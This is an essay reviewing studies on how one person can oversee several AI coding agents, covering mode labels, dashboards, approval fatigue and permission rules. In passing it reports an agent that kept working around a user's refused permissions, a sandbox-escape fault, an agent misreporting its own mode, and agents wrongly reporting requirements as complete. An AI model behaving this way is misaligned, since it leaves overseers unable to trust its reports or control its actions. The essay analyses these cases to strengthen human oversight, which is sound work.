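In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, NASA researchers Monk, Rorie and colleagues had 15 active-duty pilots of unmanned aircraft fly three 40-minute simulated scenarios, with one, three and five aircraft. The pilots had to send aircraft to target areas, keep them circling there for four or five minutes, and avoid other traffic when an alert sounded.

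| | One aircraft | Three aircraft | Five aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in which the pilot failed to keep a safe distance | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Average time spent circling longer than necessary | 16 seconds | 76 seconds | 214 seconds |
| Average number of missions completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

Pilots with five aircraft stayed safe and completed more missions, but they used each aircraft less well. Going from one aircraft to three added about 3.2 missions per extra aircraft, while going from three to five added only 1.7. The pilots said three was about the most they could comfortably manage.

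Pilots kept up with events that the system announced and fell behind on things they had to remember. They got an alert when they needed to avoid other traffic but no notice when the danger had passed, and with several aircraft they were slower to send the diverted one back to its route. When two aircraft had conflicts at the same time, pilots usually dealt with the one on their main display first and took about 30 seconds to respond to the other, twice as long as when only one aircraft was in danger.

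A programmer might likewise respond to agents that interrupt her while another, which finished without alerting her, sits idle. But the comparison with A, B and C is limited because the aircraft were all the same model and followed the same rules. The trial shows the effect of adding machines, but not how much harder supervision becomes when their modes differ.

### How many agents developers run

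In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their research organisation who regularly run several coding agents at once, to help them design a tool for such users. Eight of the 14 reported running three sessions at a time, the most common number, and most people ran between two and four. Each person's maximum was usually between three and eight, although one person also described giving small, isolated jobs to 20 cloud sessions.

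All 14 participants said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort. They missed agents that had stalled or asked a question, and lost track of which session was doing what. One "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot", while another found the work "a little more tiring". A participant who ran five or six sessions was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect", so the sessions took up close to 100% of that person's attention.

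This result and the NASA pilots' answer are not enough to conclude that the limit is three. Long and colleagues asked for people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions, so a typical number of three isn't surprising. The interviews also show how many agents people choose to run, which may be more or fewer than they can supervise well.

Data from ordinary use gives lower numbers. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, an undated analysis by the software analytics company Jellyfish Research, found that over 30 days of Claude Code use, 84% of users never ran more than two sessions at once, 11.4% reached three and 4.7% reached four or more. Even the users with the highest peaks spent over 80% of their active time with a single agent. Jellyfish Research suggests limited attention as one explanation, but can't rule out others. The data leaves out subagents and other companies' tools,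 so a programmer with one Claude Code session and two Codex sessions would count as running one agent.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR technical staff, all from January 2026. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Six of the seven averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents at once, and the heaviest user averaged 2.32. That person often had more than ten terminal sessions open, so counting windows can overstate how many agents someone is running at once.

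These numbers may already be too low, since the use of agents is growing quickly. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey published in May, 59% of respondents used agents at work, up from 31% the year before. The number of agents may also matter less than how often they ask for something. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) compares three sessions that ask frequent questions to three colleagues interrupting at once. It also describes a command that divides a large change among 5 to 30 background subagents, which would be unworkable if each asked as often as A does.

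### Signs that there are too many

People don't reliably notice when they have passed their limit. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) had 16 people direct two, four, six or eight simulated robots that collected objects from a building. They had eight minutes and lost a point for every robot still inside at the end. Scores were highest with four to six robots. People with eight could have done as well by leaving two outside, but only three of the 16 did this. The others tended to send in too many robots and then spent the last minute hurrying them out empty-handed.

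Supervisors of AI systems seem to have a similar problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study about overseeing AI, some participants realised that they had been checking less carefully only after something went wrong. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The study also found that people could interact with an AI a lot without thinking about its work, so a busy supervisor may still be supervising poorly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that human oversight can be overloaded long before any visible failure.

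The programmer should therefore look for signs that she can check instead of relying on how she feels:

- Agents often wait longer for her than she then spends on them.
- She finds an agent waiting when she thought it was working, or working when she thought it was waiting.
- She can't say what an agent may do without asking until she looks it up.
- She approves requests and can't say afterwards what was in them.
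- She spends the end of the day stopping or undoing unfinished work, as people did with eight robots.
- Her agents' shares of attention add up to more than about 70%.

The first and last of these need some records. For one day, she could note when each agent stopped, when she noticed, and when she left it working again. She could then work out the interaction and neglect times for her own agents, and how much of the waiting was unnoticed.

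### Fewer agents, longer runs or batching

**Running fewer agents** is the simplest remedy, but its effect depends on which agent she stops. In the example with recall time, stopping C only reduces the total from 93% to 79%, while stopping A reduces it to 43%. If A's work needs close approval, she could schedule it for when the others aren't running. She would also have fewer sets of rules to remember, which isn't true of the other two remedies.

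**Longer neglect times.** She can let agents work for longer by giving them better instructions. METR's heaviest user writes detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, which sometimes lets agents run for one to three hours or more. However, *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that the human time needed to specify, check and correct work stays roughly proportional to the size of the task. If that is right, doubling an agent's neglect time also doubles its interaction time, so the agent takes up almost the same share of her attention. She would save time only on recall, because she would visit the agent half as often.

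She can also lengthen the neglect time by granting more autonomy. Suppose she moves A to a mode where it works for 30 minutes and then needs a three-minute review. Including two minutes of recall, A's share of her time falls from 50% to 14%, and her total falls from 93% to 58%. This saves her about 107 minutes over five hours.

But overlooking a mistake now does more damage, because A builds on it for another 30 minutes before her next visit instead of another three. If she overlooks one ordinary mistake every five hours and catches it at the next visit, the extra repair probably takes less time than she saves. However, if A made an irreversible mistake where it would previously have asked first, and the damage took 50 hours to put right, that would cancel the time saved over about 140 hours of supervision.

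The damage may also grow faster than the running time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes how an agent can keep and reuse a wrong result, and how one error can affect several later steps. Undoing the agent's changes may not reverse their effects elsewhere, such as a message already sent, and the original mistake may be hard to trace. The shared minimum rule, that agents ask before doing anything irreversible, therefore matters more as neglect times grow.

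Batching means letting an agent's requests collect and answering several in one visit, so the supervisor has to recall its task and mode only once. It works best if the agents have other work to do in the meantime. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled several agents that share one person's attention in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* Each agent can look for missing information, ask the person for it, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. They found that an agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking early, because it loses no time while the question waits.

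They also showed that ranking the agents one by one can't always give the best order for answering, because the right choice depends on all the waiting questions together. Their method, which considers how each pair of tasks delays the other, lowered the model's cost by an average of 18–31% compared with three common rules in 864 artificial cases. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and includes no penalty for switching between agents with different rules. The programmer therefore can't use the percentages to estimate her own savings, but she could still apply the point about timing by telling B and C to ask their questions at the start and carry on with whatever the answers won't affect.

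Batching works less well for A, because A can't make its next edit until she approves it. If she checked on A once every 15 minutes, A would take three minutes of her time, work for three and sit idle for nine.

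## Showing each agent's mode, intentions and changes

The programmer leaves A idle on purpose when she batches its requests. At other times, an agent sits idle because she hasn't noticed that it is waiting, which caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. A good display could reduce these unnoticed waits. It could also save her some of the time she spends recalling which rules each agent follows, and correct a false belief before she acts on it.

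### What she needs to know about each agent

Sarter and Woods quote Earl Wiener on the three questions that pilots most often ask about cockpit automation: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? They add a fourth, "how in the world did we get into that mode?"

A supervisor of several agents needs two further answers. She needs to know what each agent may do without asking, because that differs between agents, and what has changed since she last looked, because she can't watch them all at once. If the display gives the cause of each change, it also answers Sarter and Woods's question. That leaves five questions for each agent:

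1. What is it doing?
2. Why is it doing that?
3. What will it do next?
4. What may it do without asking?
5. What has changed since I last looked?

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) give similar advice in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*. They recommend that a display show the machine's current mode, how the machine works in that mode and what would make it change modes. They also recommend showing current information alongside past and expected future information. They drew their 14 heuristics from 120 articles and revised them after feedback from two groups of practitioners, but write that the heuristics still need testing in practice.

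Some of the five answers are more reliable than others. The harness, the software that runs a model's actions and enforces its permissions, has exact records of what the agent is running, what it may do without asking and what has changed. The answers about why the agent is taking an action and what it will do next depend partly on its plan, which may be wrong or change a minute later. A display should clearly distinguish the answers that come from records from those that depend on the agent's plan.

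### Degani's method for finding states that look alike

A display can show a lot of information and still make two different situations look the same. Andre and Degani show how to find such cases, using as their example the cruise control that sent Degani's car into the intersection. They model the environment, the user's task, the controls, the displays and the machine together. Each has its own states, and a change in one can trigger a change in another. They then compare the machine's states with those that the user can tell apart.

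| Level | State of the cruise control | What happens when the driver lifts her foot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | The car keeps slowing |
| 2 | On, no speed stored | The car keeps slowing |
| 3 | On, speed stored, but disengaged by the brake | The car keeps slowing |
| 4 | Engaged, with the driver overriding it | The car slows to the stored speed and holds it |
| 5 | Active | Her foot is already off the pedal |

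Levels 2 and 4 look the same to the driver, but the same action has different results in each. Andre and Degani call such a system non-deterministic, meaning the user can't predict what it will do from what she can see.

If one command has different results in two states, any display must make those states look different. Doing nothing counts as a command here, since an agent may carry on working while its supervisor stays silent.

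The test also shows which differences a display can leave out. If all the driver could do was lift her foot, levels 2 and 3 could share a label. But the car also has a "resume" button. At level 3 it returns the car to the stored speed, while at level 2 there is no speed to return to, so the two levels need different labels.

For AI agents, a tool designer could apply the method in four steps:

1. List the combinations of settings that the agents can be in, starting from a permissions table like the programmer's.
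2. Group the combinations that look the same on the screen.
3. Within each group, go through the instructions that a supervisor might give, including none at all, and compare the results.
4. Where the results differ, change the display or remove the difference.

For larger systems, software can make the comparison. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu) reviews methods for proving mathematically that a model of a system has or lacks some property. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* (Barshi, Degani and colleagues) uses formal models to examine two fatal crashes in which the crews couldn't overcome the effects of an automatic system. But a proof about a model holds for the real system only if the model includes everything that affects the property being proved.

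For AI agents, such a model can include the permissions, which are mostly fixed rules, but not everything an agent might choose to do within them. The designer should therefore compare the agents by what each is allowed to do without asking, even if an agent usually behaves more cautiously.

### Two agents labelled "auto"

Suppose the programmer adds two agents, D and E, to prepare software releases. Both show the label "auto", but D asks before publishing a release and E doesn't.

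| What the programmer does | D | E | Same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells it to fix a failing test | Edits the code without asking | Edits the code without asking | Yes |
| Tells it to get version 2.4 ready | Builds the release, then asks before publishing | Builds the release and may publish it | No |
| Says nothing for an hour after the build | Waits | May publish the release | No |
| Tells it to stop | Stops | Stops | Yes |

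The shared label works for the first and last rows. In the two middle rows, the programmer could publish an unfinished version to her users because she expected E to ask. The display therefore fails the test, even though "auto" may accurately describe each agent's mode.

Showing D in blue and E in green would technically pass, but she would have to remember what the colours meant. Small differences don't help much either, as with "3.3" and "33" at Strasbourg. Sarter and Woods point out that two such targets look almost the same on the display, though pilots would say them aloud very differently. Labels such as "auto, asks before release" and "auto, releases without asking" put the difference into words she can't easily confuse.

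The programmer can't label every difference between D and E, which might also handle temporary files differently, because the label would be too long to read. It makes sense to start with the actions that are hardest to undo. She could also change E's settings so that it asks before publishing, and then the two agents could share a label for releases.

### Comparing the remedies

Changing E's settings is a way to have **fewer modes**, one of the remedies Sarter and Woods list. It is the only remedy on their list that doesn't require the supervisor to notice anything. They warn that designers have reasons to keep adding modes, because customers want different things and no one method suits all conditions. The programmer can't remove modes from Claude Code or Codex, but she can decide not to use them. The evidence for using fewer modes is indirect and comes from the Air Force experiments on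 similar and mixed levels of automation.

**Persistent labels** always show the mode. The US federal rule for airliners (eCFR) requires an indication of the current mode and of any armed modes, transitions and reversions. An armed mode is ready to take over when certain conditions arise, and a reversion is an automatic return to another mode. An agent's label could include "will switch to auto when you approve the plan".

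Each agent's mode needs a label, because without one the supervisor has to rely on memory. But people overlook labels, as the Asiana crew and the pilots in Boeing's research did, so a label mainly helps someone who already has a reason to look at it.

**Alerts on change** are meant to give her that reason. Sarter and Woods suggest using sound or touch, because an operator's eyes are often occupied. The NASA trial gives alerts some support, since pilots kept up best with events the system announced.

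But people also dismiss alerts. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 56% accepted malicious code from an agent even though a monitor had explicitly warned them about it. Those warnings concerned sabotage rather than mode changes, but a supervisor could ignore either kind. Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by how forcefully they intervene, from showing information, to highlighting it, to interrupting the user, to stopping the work or taking over. They recommend using force sparingly, because a misleading alert can do more harm if it is forceful than if it is quiet.

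How forceful an alert is should probably depend on whether the agent is gaining or losing freedom. If an agent gains freedom, the alert should interrupt the supervisor, or at least stay on the screen until she dismisses it. If an agent becomes more cautious, changing its label is probably enough until it stops and needs her input.

**History displays** show what led to the present state. Sarter and Woods describe a trace of past instructions and behaviour that continues into the predicted future. They note that the prediction would have to account for future events, which makes it hard to build. The record of the past is much easier to build for agents, because the harness can log every mode change with its time and cause. An entry might read "10:32, B's network access turned on, project settings edited by Sam". Sarter and Woods presented the display as a concept and reported no test of it.

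Long and colleagues asked 16 developers about running several agents, and 15 had difficulty reconstructing why the agents had made their decisions. The developers then tried ParallelPilot and rated its live dashboard 6.88 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 5.09 for its session logs. They apparently want a history of what agents did, but find it more useful to see what agents are doing now.

**Forcing functions** block an action until the person corrects the problem. Sarter and Woods describe several kinds, in which the system prevents the user from giving an impossible command, does nothing in response to an illegal one, or discusses with the user what she meant and helps her turn it into a legal command.

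Sarter and Woods object that these designs work only if each intention has just one legal action, or if the system can infer what the user intended and compare it with what she did. It would also need enough information about the situation to judge whether the action was appropriate. Otherwise it has to question almost everything, so it will interrupt too often and at the wrong times.

The programmer's instruction to clear out the old test data shows the difficulty. B was allowed to carry out the command, so the harness could have caught the mistake only by inferring that she expected to see each deletion first, and nothing in her words showed this. A language model might infer her expectation more accurately than the software of 1993, but the inference would still be a guess.

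A forcing function can avoid the objection if it is triggered by the agent's state rather than her intentions. For example, after an agent gains a new permission, the harness could hold her next instruction to that agent and show her the permission before she sends it. This would interrupt her once per change, whatever she intended. It wouldn't have caught the original mistake, because B's settings hadn't changed. Nobody seems to have tested it with agents.

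Sarter and Woods also consider a stronger requirement, that every team member, human or machine, agree to each input before it takes effect. This would help everyone keep track, but they doubt it makes sense to give people more to check when automation is supposed to reduce their work.

### What a dashboard changed for 16 developers

ParallelPilot combines several of these ideas, and Long and colleagues tested it in August 2026. Their 16 participants worked at one company, and all but one described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running several agents. Each participant worked on two small software projects, one with the tool and one without, and had 20 minutes per project to complete six tickets (small, defined pieces of work). The researchers varied the order of the projects and which one participants did with the tool. Without ParallelPilot, participants could still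 open several GitHub Copilot sessions, plan with the assistant and keep notes.

The tool has a planning page, a logger and a live dashboard. The planning page finds tasks that depend on each other or would change the same file. The dashboard shows a card for each task, with its status, the files touched and a one-line summary. The card is blue while the task is running. If the agent stalls, hits an error or asks a question, the card turns yellow and blinks. When the agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green and prompts the developer to check the result.

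| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

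The first five differences, including the 63% rise in tickets completed per minute, were statistically significant, but the last two weren't. Participants' rating of how well they knew what each agent was working on rose from 4.00 to 5.06, which narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

Long and colleagues suggest that knowing when an agent needs help is different from knowing what to do about it. Some participants said they understood the work better when they had to reconstruct each agent's progress themselves. One described relying on the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation".

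It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the dashboard, because participants used all the parts of ParallelPilot together. Those who reported the biggest improvements in planning and coordination tended to show the biggest gains in tickets completed. Improvements in monitoring were associated with feeling more efficient, but not significantly with completing more tickets. The developers didn't have to review the code thoroughly, so the trial can't show whether they missed more mistakes as they sped up.

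The dashboard that Long and colleagues describe had no field for permissions. Its yellow cards would show the programmer that A was waiting, which addresses the unnoticed waits. But D and E would both appear as blue cards marked "running", so the display would fail Degani's test. The trial's results support showing which agents need attention. The trial couldn't test whether showing what each agent may do prevents mode errors, because all the agents were Copilot sessions and the researchers didn't compare different permissions.

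### Reading what an agent has done

A more detailed display might help developers who knew when to intervene but not how. Many agents already produce a trace, a record of their steps that often includes reasons and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in traces from a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all from a large technology company.

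In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could read the agent's ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price, so it estimated one, and only three of those participants noticed.

The second study compared three shorter summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary that included citations, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is only suggestive. The participants' explanations are more useful than the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include an error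 such as a wrong price.

In the last study, the researchers compared the full trace alone with a new design that linked it to the list of requirements and assumptions. Participants correctly judged 37 of 48 answers with the new design and 35 of 48 with the trace alone, which isn't a meaningful difference. The published figures imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either design. When they found an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the trace alone. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the trace alone.

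Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed. A requirement got a check mark when the agent reported it as complete, even if the report was wrong.

These studies measured whether people could judge an agent's answer, not whether they knew what it was allowed to do. Each had only 12 participants, so the size of the effects is uncertain. The findings are still a reason to be careful with the "why" and "next" parts of a display, because a fluent explanation could reassure the programmer without helping her judge the work. It would be safer to keep these parts short, link them to the agent's changes, and include the information participants had asked for about what the agent assumed or failed to find.

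### Why the label should come from the harness

An agent's account of its own mode can be wrong too. In *Agent does not recognize its own mode*, an undated post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reported that an agent claimed to be in Ask mode when it was in Agent mode. The user wrote that agents had several times failed to act according to their mode. A single report doesn't show how common this is, and the post doesn't give a cause.

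A language model can report its mode correctly only if the text it is working from includes its current mode. The harness controls whether each action goes ahead, so if the mode the model reports differs from the harness's setting, the harness's setting determines whether the programmer gets an approval request.

The FAA's *Flight director systems* (1977), a rule about equipment that gives pilots steering guidance, required an indication of the current mode and didn't allow the position of the selector switch to serve as one. The current rule in the eCFR keeps that ban. The switch shows what the pilot selected, but the system may have changed modes since. An agent's settings file has the same weakness, because a session may have started in a different mode or changed since.

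The label should describe the agent's effective permissions. The mode's name alone isn't enough, even when the harness supplies it, as the `python` rule in Claude Code's Manual mode showed.

The harness can also have faults, such as the one that let Claude Code run some commands outside its sandbox. So it would help to show the last action the agent took without asking. If the record "deleted 12 files at 10:41, no request" appears beneath the label "asks before deleting", the programmer can see that something is wrong without knowing the cause.

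### A status line for agents A, B and C

With the permissions from the programmer's table, her display at 10:45 might look like this:

| Agent | Now | Why | Next | Without asking you | Since you last looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Claude Code) | **Waiting for you** since 10:41 | Your request, 10:20: update the setup guide | Edit the guide, if you approve | Reads files | Stopped to ask |
| B (Codex) | Deleting files | Your request, 10:40: clear out old test data | Plan: run the tests | Edits and deletes in the project and `/tmp`; asks before pushing | Deleted 12 files |
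| C (Claude Code) | Editing the login page | Plan you approved, 9:15 | Plan: push to the main branch | Edits the project; pushes if the reviewing model allows it | Changed 6 files |

Each field needs a defined source. "Now", "Without asking you" and "Since you last looked" come from the harness. "Why" points to the instruction or plan that started the work, not to an explanation the agent writes afterwards. "Next" comes from the agent unless the harness is holding a request, and the word "Plan" marks it as subject to change.

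The rows pass Degani's test for the mistakes in the original example. B's row shows that an instruction to clear out data will take effect at once. When A and C are both quiet, their rows show that A is waiting and C is editing. If a colleague turned on B's network access, "asks before pushing" would no longer be reliable. The harness should then recalculate B's permissions, add the change and its cause to the last column, and highlight the row until the programmer dismisses it. Opening B's window shouldn't clear the highlight, because she may open it without reading the row.

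A row on a second monitor may still not help when she is acting on a habit she formed with A, so the permission should also appear where she types. B's input box could show "B deletes project files without asking" before she writes anything. The message would take up little space, and she would have to look at that part of the screen anyway. Only a trial could show whether she would still read it after a month.

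Six columns for each of ten agents would be too much. The display could instead group agents with the same effective permissions under one heading and show the full row only for an agent that needs the programmer, has changed or is about to do something she can't undo. "Without asking you" should be the last field removed, because she can often work out what an agent is doing from the files it changes, but she may not find out what it was allowed to do until it has done it.

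## Answering approval requests from agents that ask about different things

The programmer may rely on approval requests more than on any display because the requests interrupt her. But they are a poor guide to what her agents are doing if each agent asks about different things.

### What it means when an agent doesn't ask

When A sends no request, it may be reading files, which it can do without approval, it may have finished, or it may be waiting for an answer to an earlier request that she hasn't noticed. B sends no request while it edits and deletes files within its limits. When C sends no request, it may already have taken a risky action that the reviewing model approved.

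An hour without a request would be unusual for a busy agent that needs her approval, but normal for one with an automated reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions with the reviewer stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

An agent's silence after a refusal is harder to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) describes a software practitioner who was debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. The practitioner refused several requests, and after a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. It may have found a method that needed no permission, which is often what a user wants. But the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limits that the refusals were meant to set, and felt that the agent had worked around them.

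### What happens if the supervisor doesn't answer

What happens when the programmer doesn't answer also depends on the agent. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after she approves. Under management by exception, it announces an action and carries it out unless she stops it. If she had one agent of each kind and went to lunch without answering them, the first would wait for her and the second would go ahead.

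A works by consent. B and C don't strictly work by exception, because they don't announce their actions beforehand and give her time to object. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, reproduce a ten-level scale of automation from 1978 in which consent is level 5 and exception is level 6. B and C are closer to levels 7 and 8, where the machine acts first and then informs the person (level 7) or informs her only if she asks (level 8).

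The waiting times discussed earlier came from an MIT experiment with four simulated aircraft. Three participants worked with management by exception, which let them veto each arming or firing through a box on the screen. The other nine armed and fired the weapons themselves, with help from a table of times, a timeline, or a timeline with scheduling advice.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) found that management by exception did best on several measures. Aircraft spent less total time waiting than in any other version, although only the difference from the plain table was statistically significant (p = 0.022; the others were 0.053 and 0.078). Participants also understood the current situation best, probably because they had fewer actions to perform and more time to watch. In the harder session, their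 overall scores were significantly higher than those of people with scheduling advice (p = 0.032), but not significantly higher than those of people with the table or the plain timeline.

The drawback was that aircraft sometimes destroyed the wrong targets. During each session, commanders took a few targets off the list and announced this with a message and a sound. There were only eight mistaken attacks in the whole experiment, one in the easier session and seven in the harder one. The report's summary calls them strikes on friendly targets and says that the exception version led to more of them. It did lead to more than the two timeline versions, but people with the plain table, who fired every weapon themselves, made the most. The differences between versions were not close to statistically significant (p = 0.878).

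The experiment is therefore weak evidence that exception causes more wrong strikes, but Mitchell and colleagues plausibly explain the ones that occurred. People with exception apparently treated planning as their job and seemed content to leave the firing to the computer without checking it against the latest orders. When they correctly cancelled an action, they used the veto box in only five of 13 cases. In the others, they removed the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps.

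The mistakes with the plain table are just as relevant to agent A, because requiring a person to act doesn't guarantee that she makes a decision each time. The participants who used that table coped with a heavy workload by checking the displays in a fixed pattern. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the pattern became automatic and led to some of the wrong strikes.

None of the versions tested strict consent, in which the computer proposes firing and the participant approves. The version with scheduling advice was the closest, but it did badly because people got absorbed in the schedule, a problem separate from consent. Cummings and Mitchell cite two earlier studies that compared consent with exception more directly. Consent did better in one, and the other found no difference.

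Cummings and Mitchell conclude that exception may be unsuitable where a wrong action would do serious harm, as with weapons, but may suit tasks such as reconnaissance. For AI agents, it seems reasonable to limit exception to actions that the programmer can undo. The time allowed for a veto also has to match how often she checks the agent. If she checks C every 45 minutes, a 30-second countdown gives her almost no chance to stop an action.

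### How A's requests affect her answers to C

Suppose A sends the programmer 40 requests an hour. She comes to expect an agent to ask before it does anything important, so she may then take C's silence to mean that it hasn't done anything important. This is negative transfer, as is giving B the kind of rough instruction that is safe with A.

She may also carry over a habit of approving from one agent to another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue. In an Anthropic test reported by the website Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 40 requests an hour, A alone would bring the programmer to 50 in an hour and a quarter. If C then made its first request of the day, she might answer it as carelessly as she answers A's.

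Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result, because they missed about 83% of dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. Some may not have recognised the danger or may have expected nearly everything to be safe, and a break from A's requests would not fix either problem.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but it thinks most of those prompts concern safe, routine commands. Codex's automated reviewer, which can't get tired, approves around 99% of the requests it receives. To detect fatigue, researchers need to know how many dangerous requests a person approves.

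No study seems to have tested whether fatigue from one agent's requests carries over to another's, but there is some reason to expect it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people make routine decisions quickly and automatically, and don't easily switch to slow, careful thinking in the middle of a task. A rare request from C would require that switch just after a run of easy ones from A.

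### Checking the requests that are most likely to be harmful

The programmer can't check everything carefully, so it matters which requests she checks. In a made-up example, A makes 40 requests an hour and 1 in 200 is harmful, while C makes one request an hour and 1 in 5 is harmful. Each agent makes an average of 0.2 harmful requests an hour. The example assumes that she catches the harm in every request she checks and approves the rest.

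| What she checks | Checks an hour | Harmful requests missed, A | Harmful requests missed, C | Total missed an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each agent's requests | 8.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 10% of A's and all of C's | 5 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| All of A's and none of C's | 40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% of each agent's requests | 4.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

A check on one of C's requests is 40 times as likely to catch a harmful request as a check on one of A's. If she checks all of C's requests and fewer of A's, she makes fewer checks overall and misses a harmful request about every five and a half hours instead of every three.

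This works only if she knows which agent is asking. If she means to follow the second plan but mistakes C's requests for A's, she gets the result in the last row, which is worse than checking 20% of everything.

Real checks will miss some harmful requests. If she caught only half of the harmful requests she checked, she would miss 0.36 an hour under the first plan and 0.29 under the second, so the second would still be better, but by less. The example also treats every harm as equally bad. Under the earlier rule, which compares the time to review an action with the time to repair it, an ordinary edit by A wouldn't justify a check, but a deletion that takes 50 hours to repair would. So she should choose which 10% of A's requests to check by what they could damage, rather than at random.

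C's requests could well be riskier than A's in practice. In Claude Code's auto mode, a request often reaches the user because the classifier has just blocked several actions, or because the user wrote a rule for that kind of action. A's requests aren't filtered this way.

### How practitioners decide what to allow

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers to many of the questions.

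Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some look only at part of a request, such as the file it names (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

People pay more attention when a request seems risky or out of place. In the survey, 76.6% check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Read-only access makes 98.1% more willing to approve a request, and an isolated environment makes 82.2% more willing. Respondents most firmly refuse access to sensitive data, which 61.7% would never allow, and administrator rights, which 56.1% would never grant.

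These rules of thumb are sensible, but most of them require the supervisor to know what is normal for the agent. A routinely asks to write files, but C can edit the project without asking, so a write request from C should surprise the supervisor. Someone who judges both agents by A's standard won't notice that C's request is unusual.

The answers probably overstate how careful people are, because volunteers were describing their own behaviour. Anthropic's testers, whose decisions were recorded, stopped fewer than one in five dangerous commands. Salerno and colleagues also didn't study whether experience with one agent changes how people answer requests from another.

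### Whether rules written in advance help

If people tire of approval requests, they could decide what to allow beforehand, when they are fresh. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions, including reading private messages and buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for (overreach).

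One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model allowed eight of the actions and sent the other ten to the participant. The third group wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
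| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests per person | 7 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Overreach requests that participants approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. The 14.5-point gap between the rule writers and automated review was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of approval requests but didn't reliably save time.

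The rules failed mainly because they postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when the assistant asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. In 56 requests, the assistant asked to do something that the participant had said before the task it should never do, and participants approved 24 of these requests.

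This group may have approved more because they felt that their rules had already removed the dangerous requests, but Yan didn't collect their reasons. Some approvals were also harmless, since the requests counted as overreach included phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Leaving out the phone call lowers the approval rates to about 32%, 40% and 61% but doesn't change the pattern.

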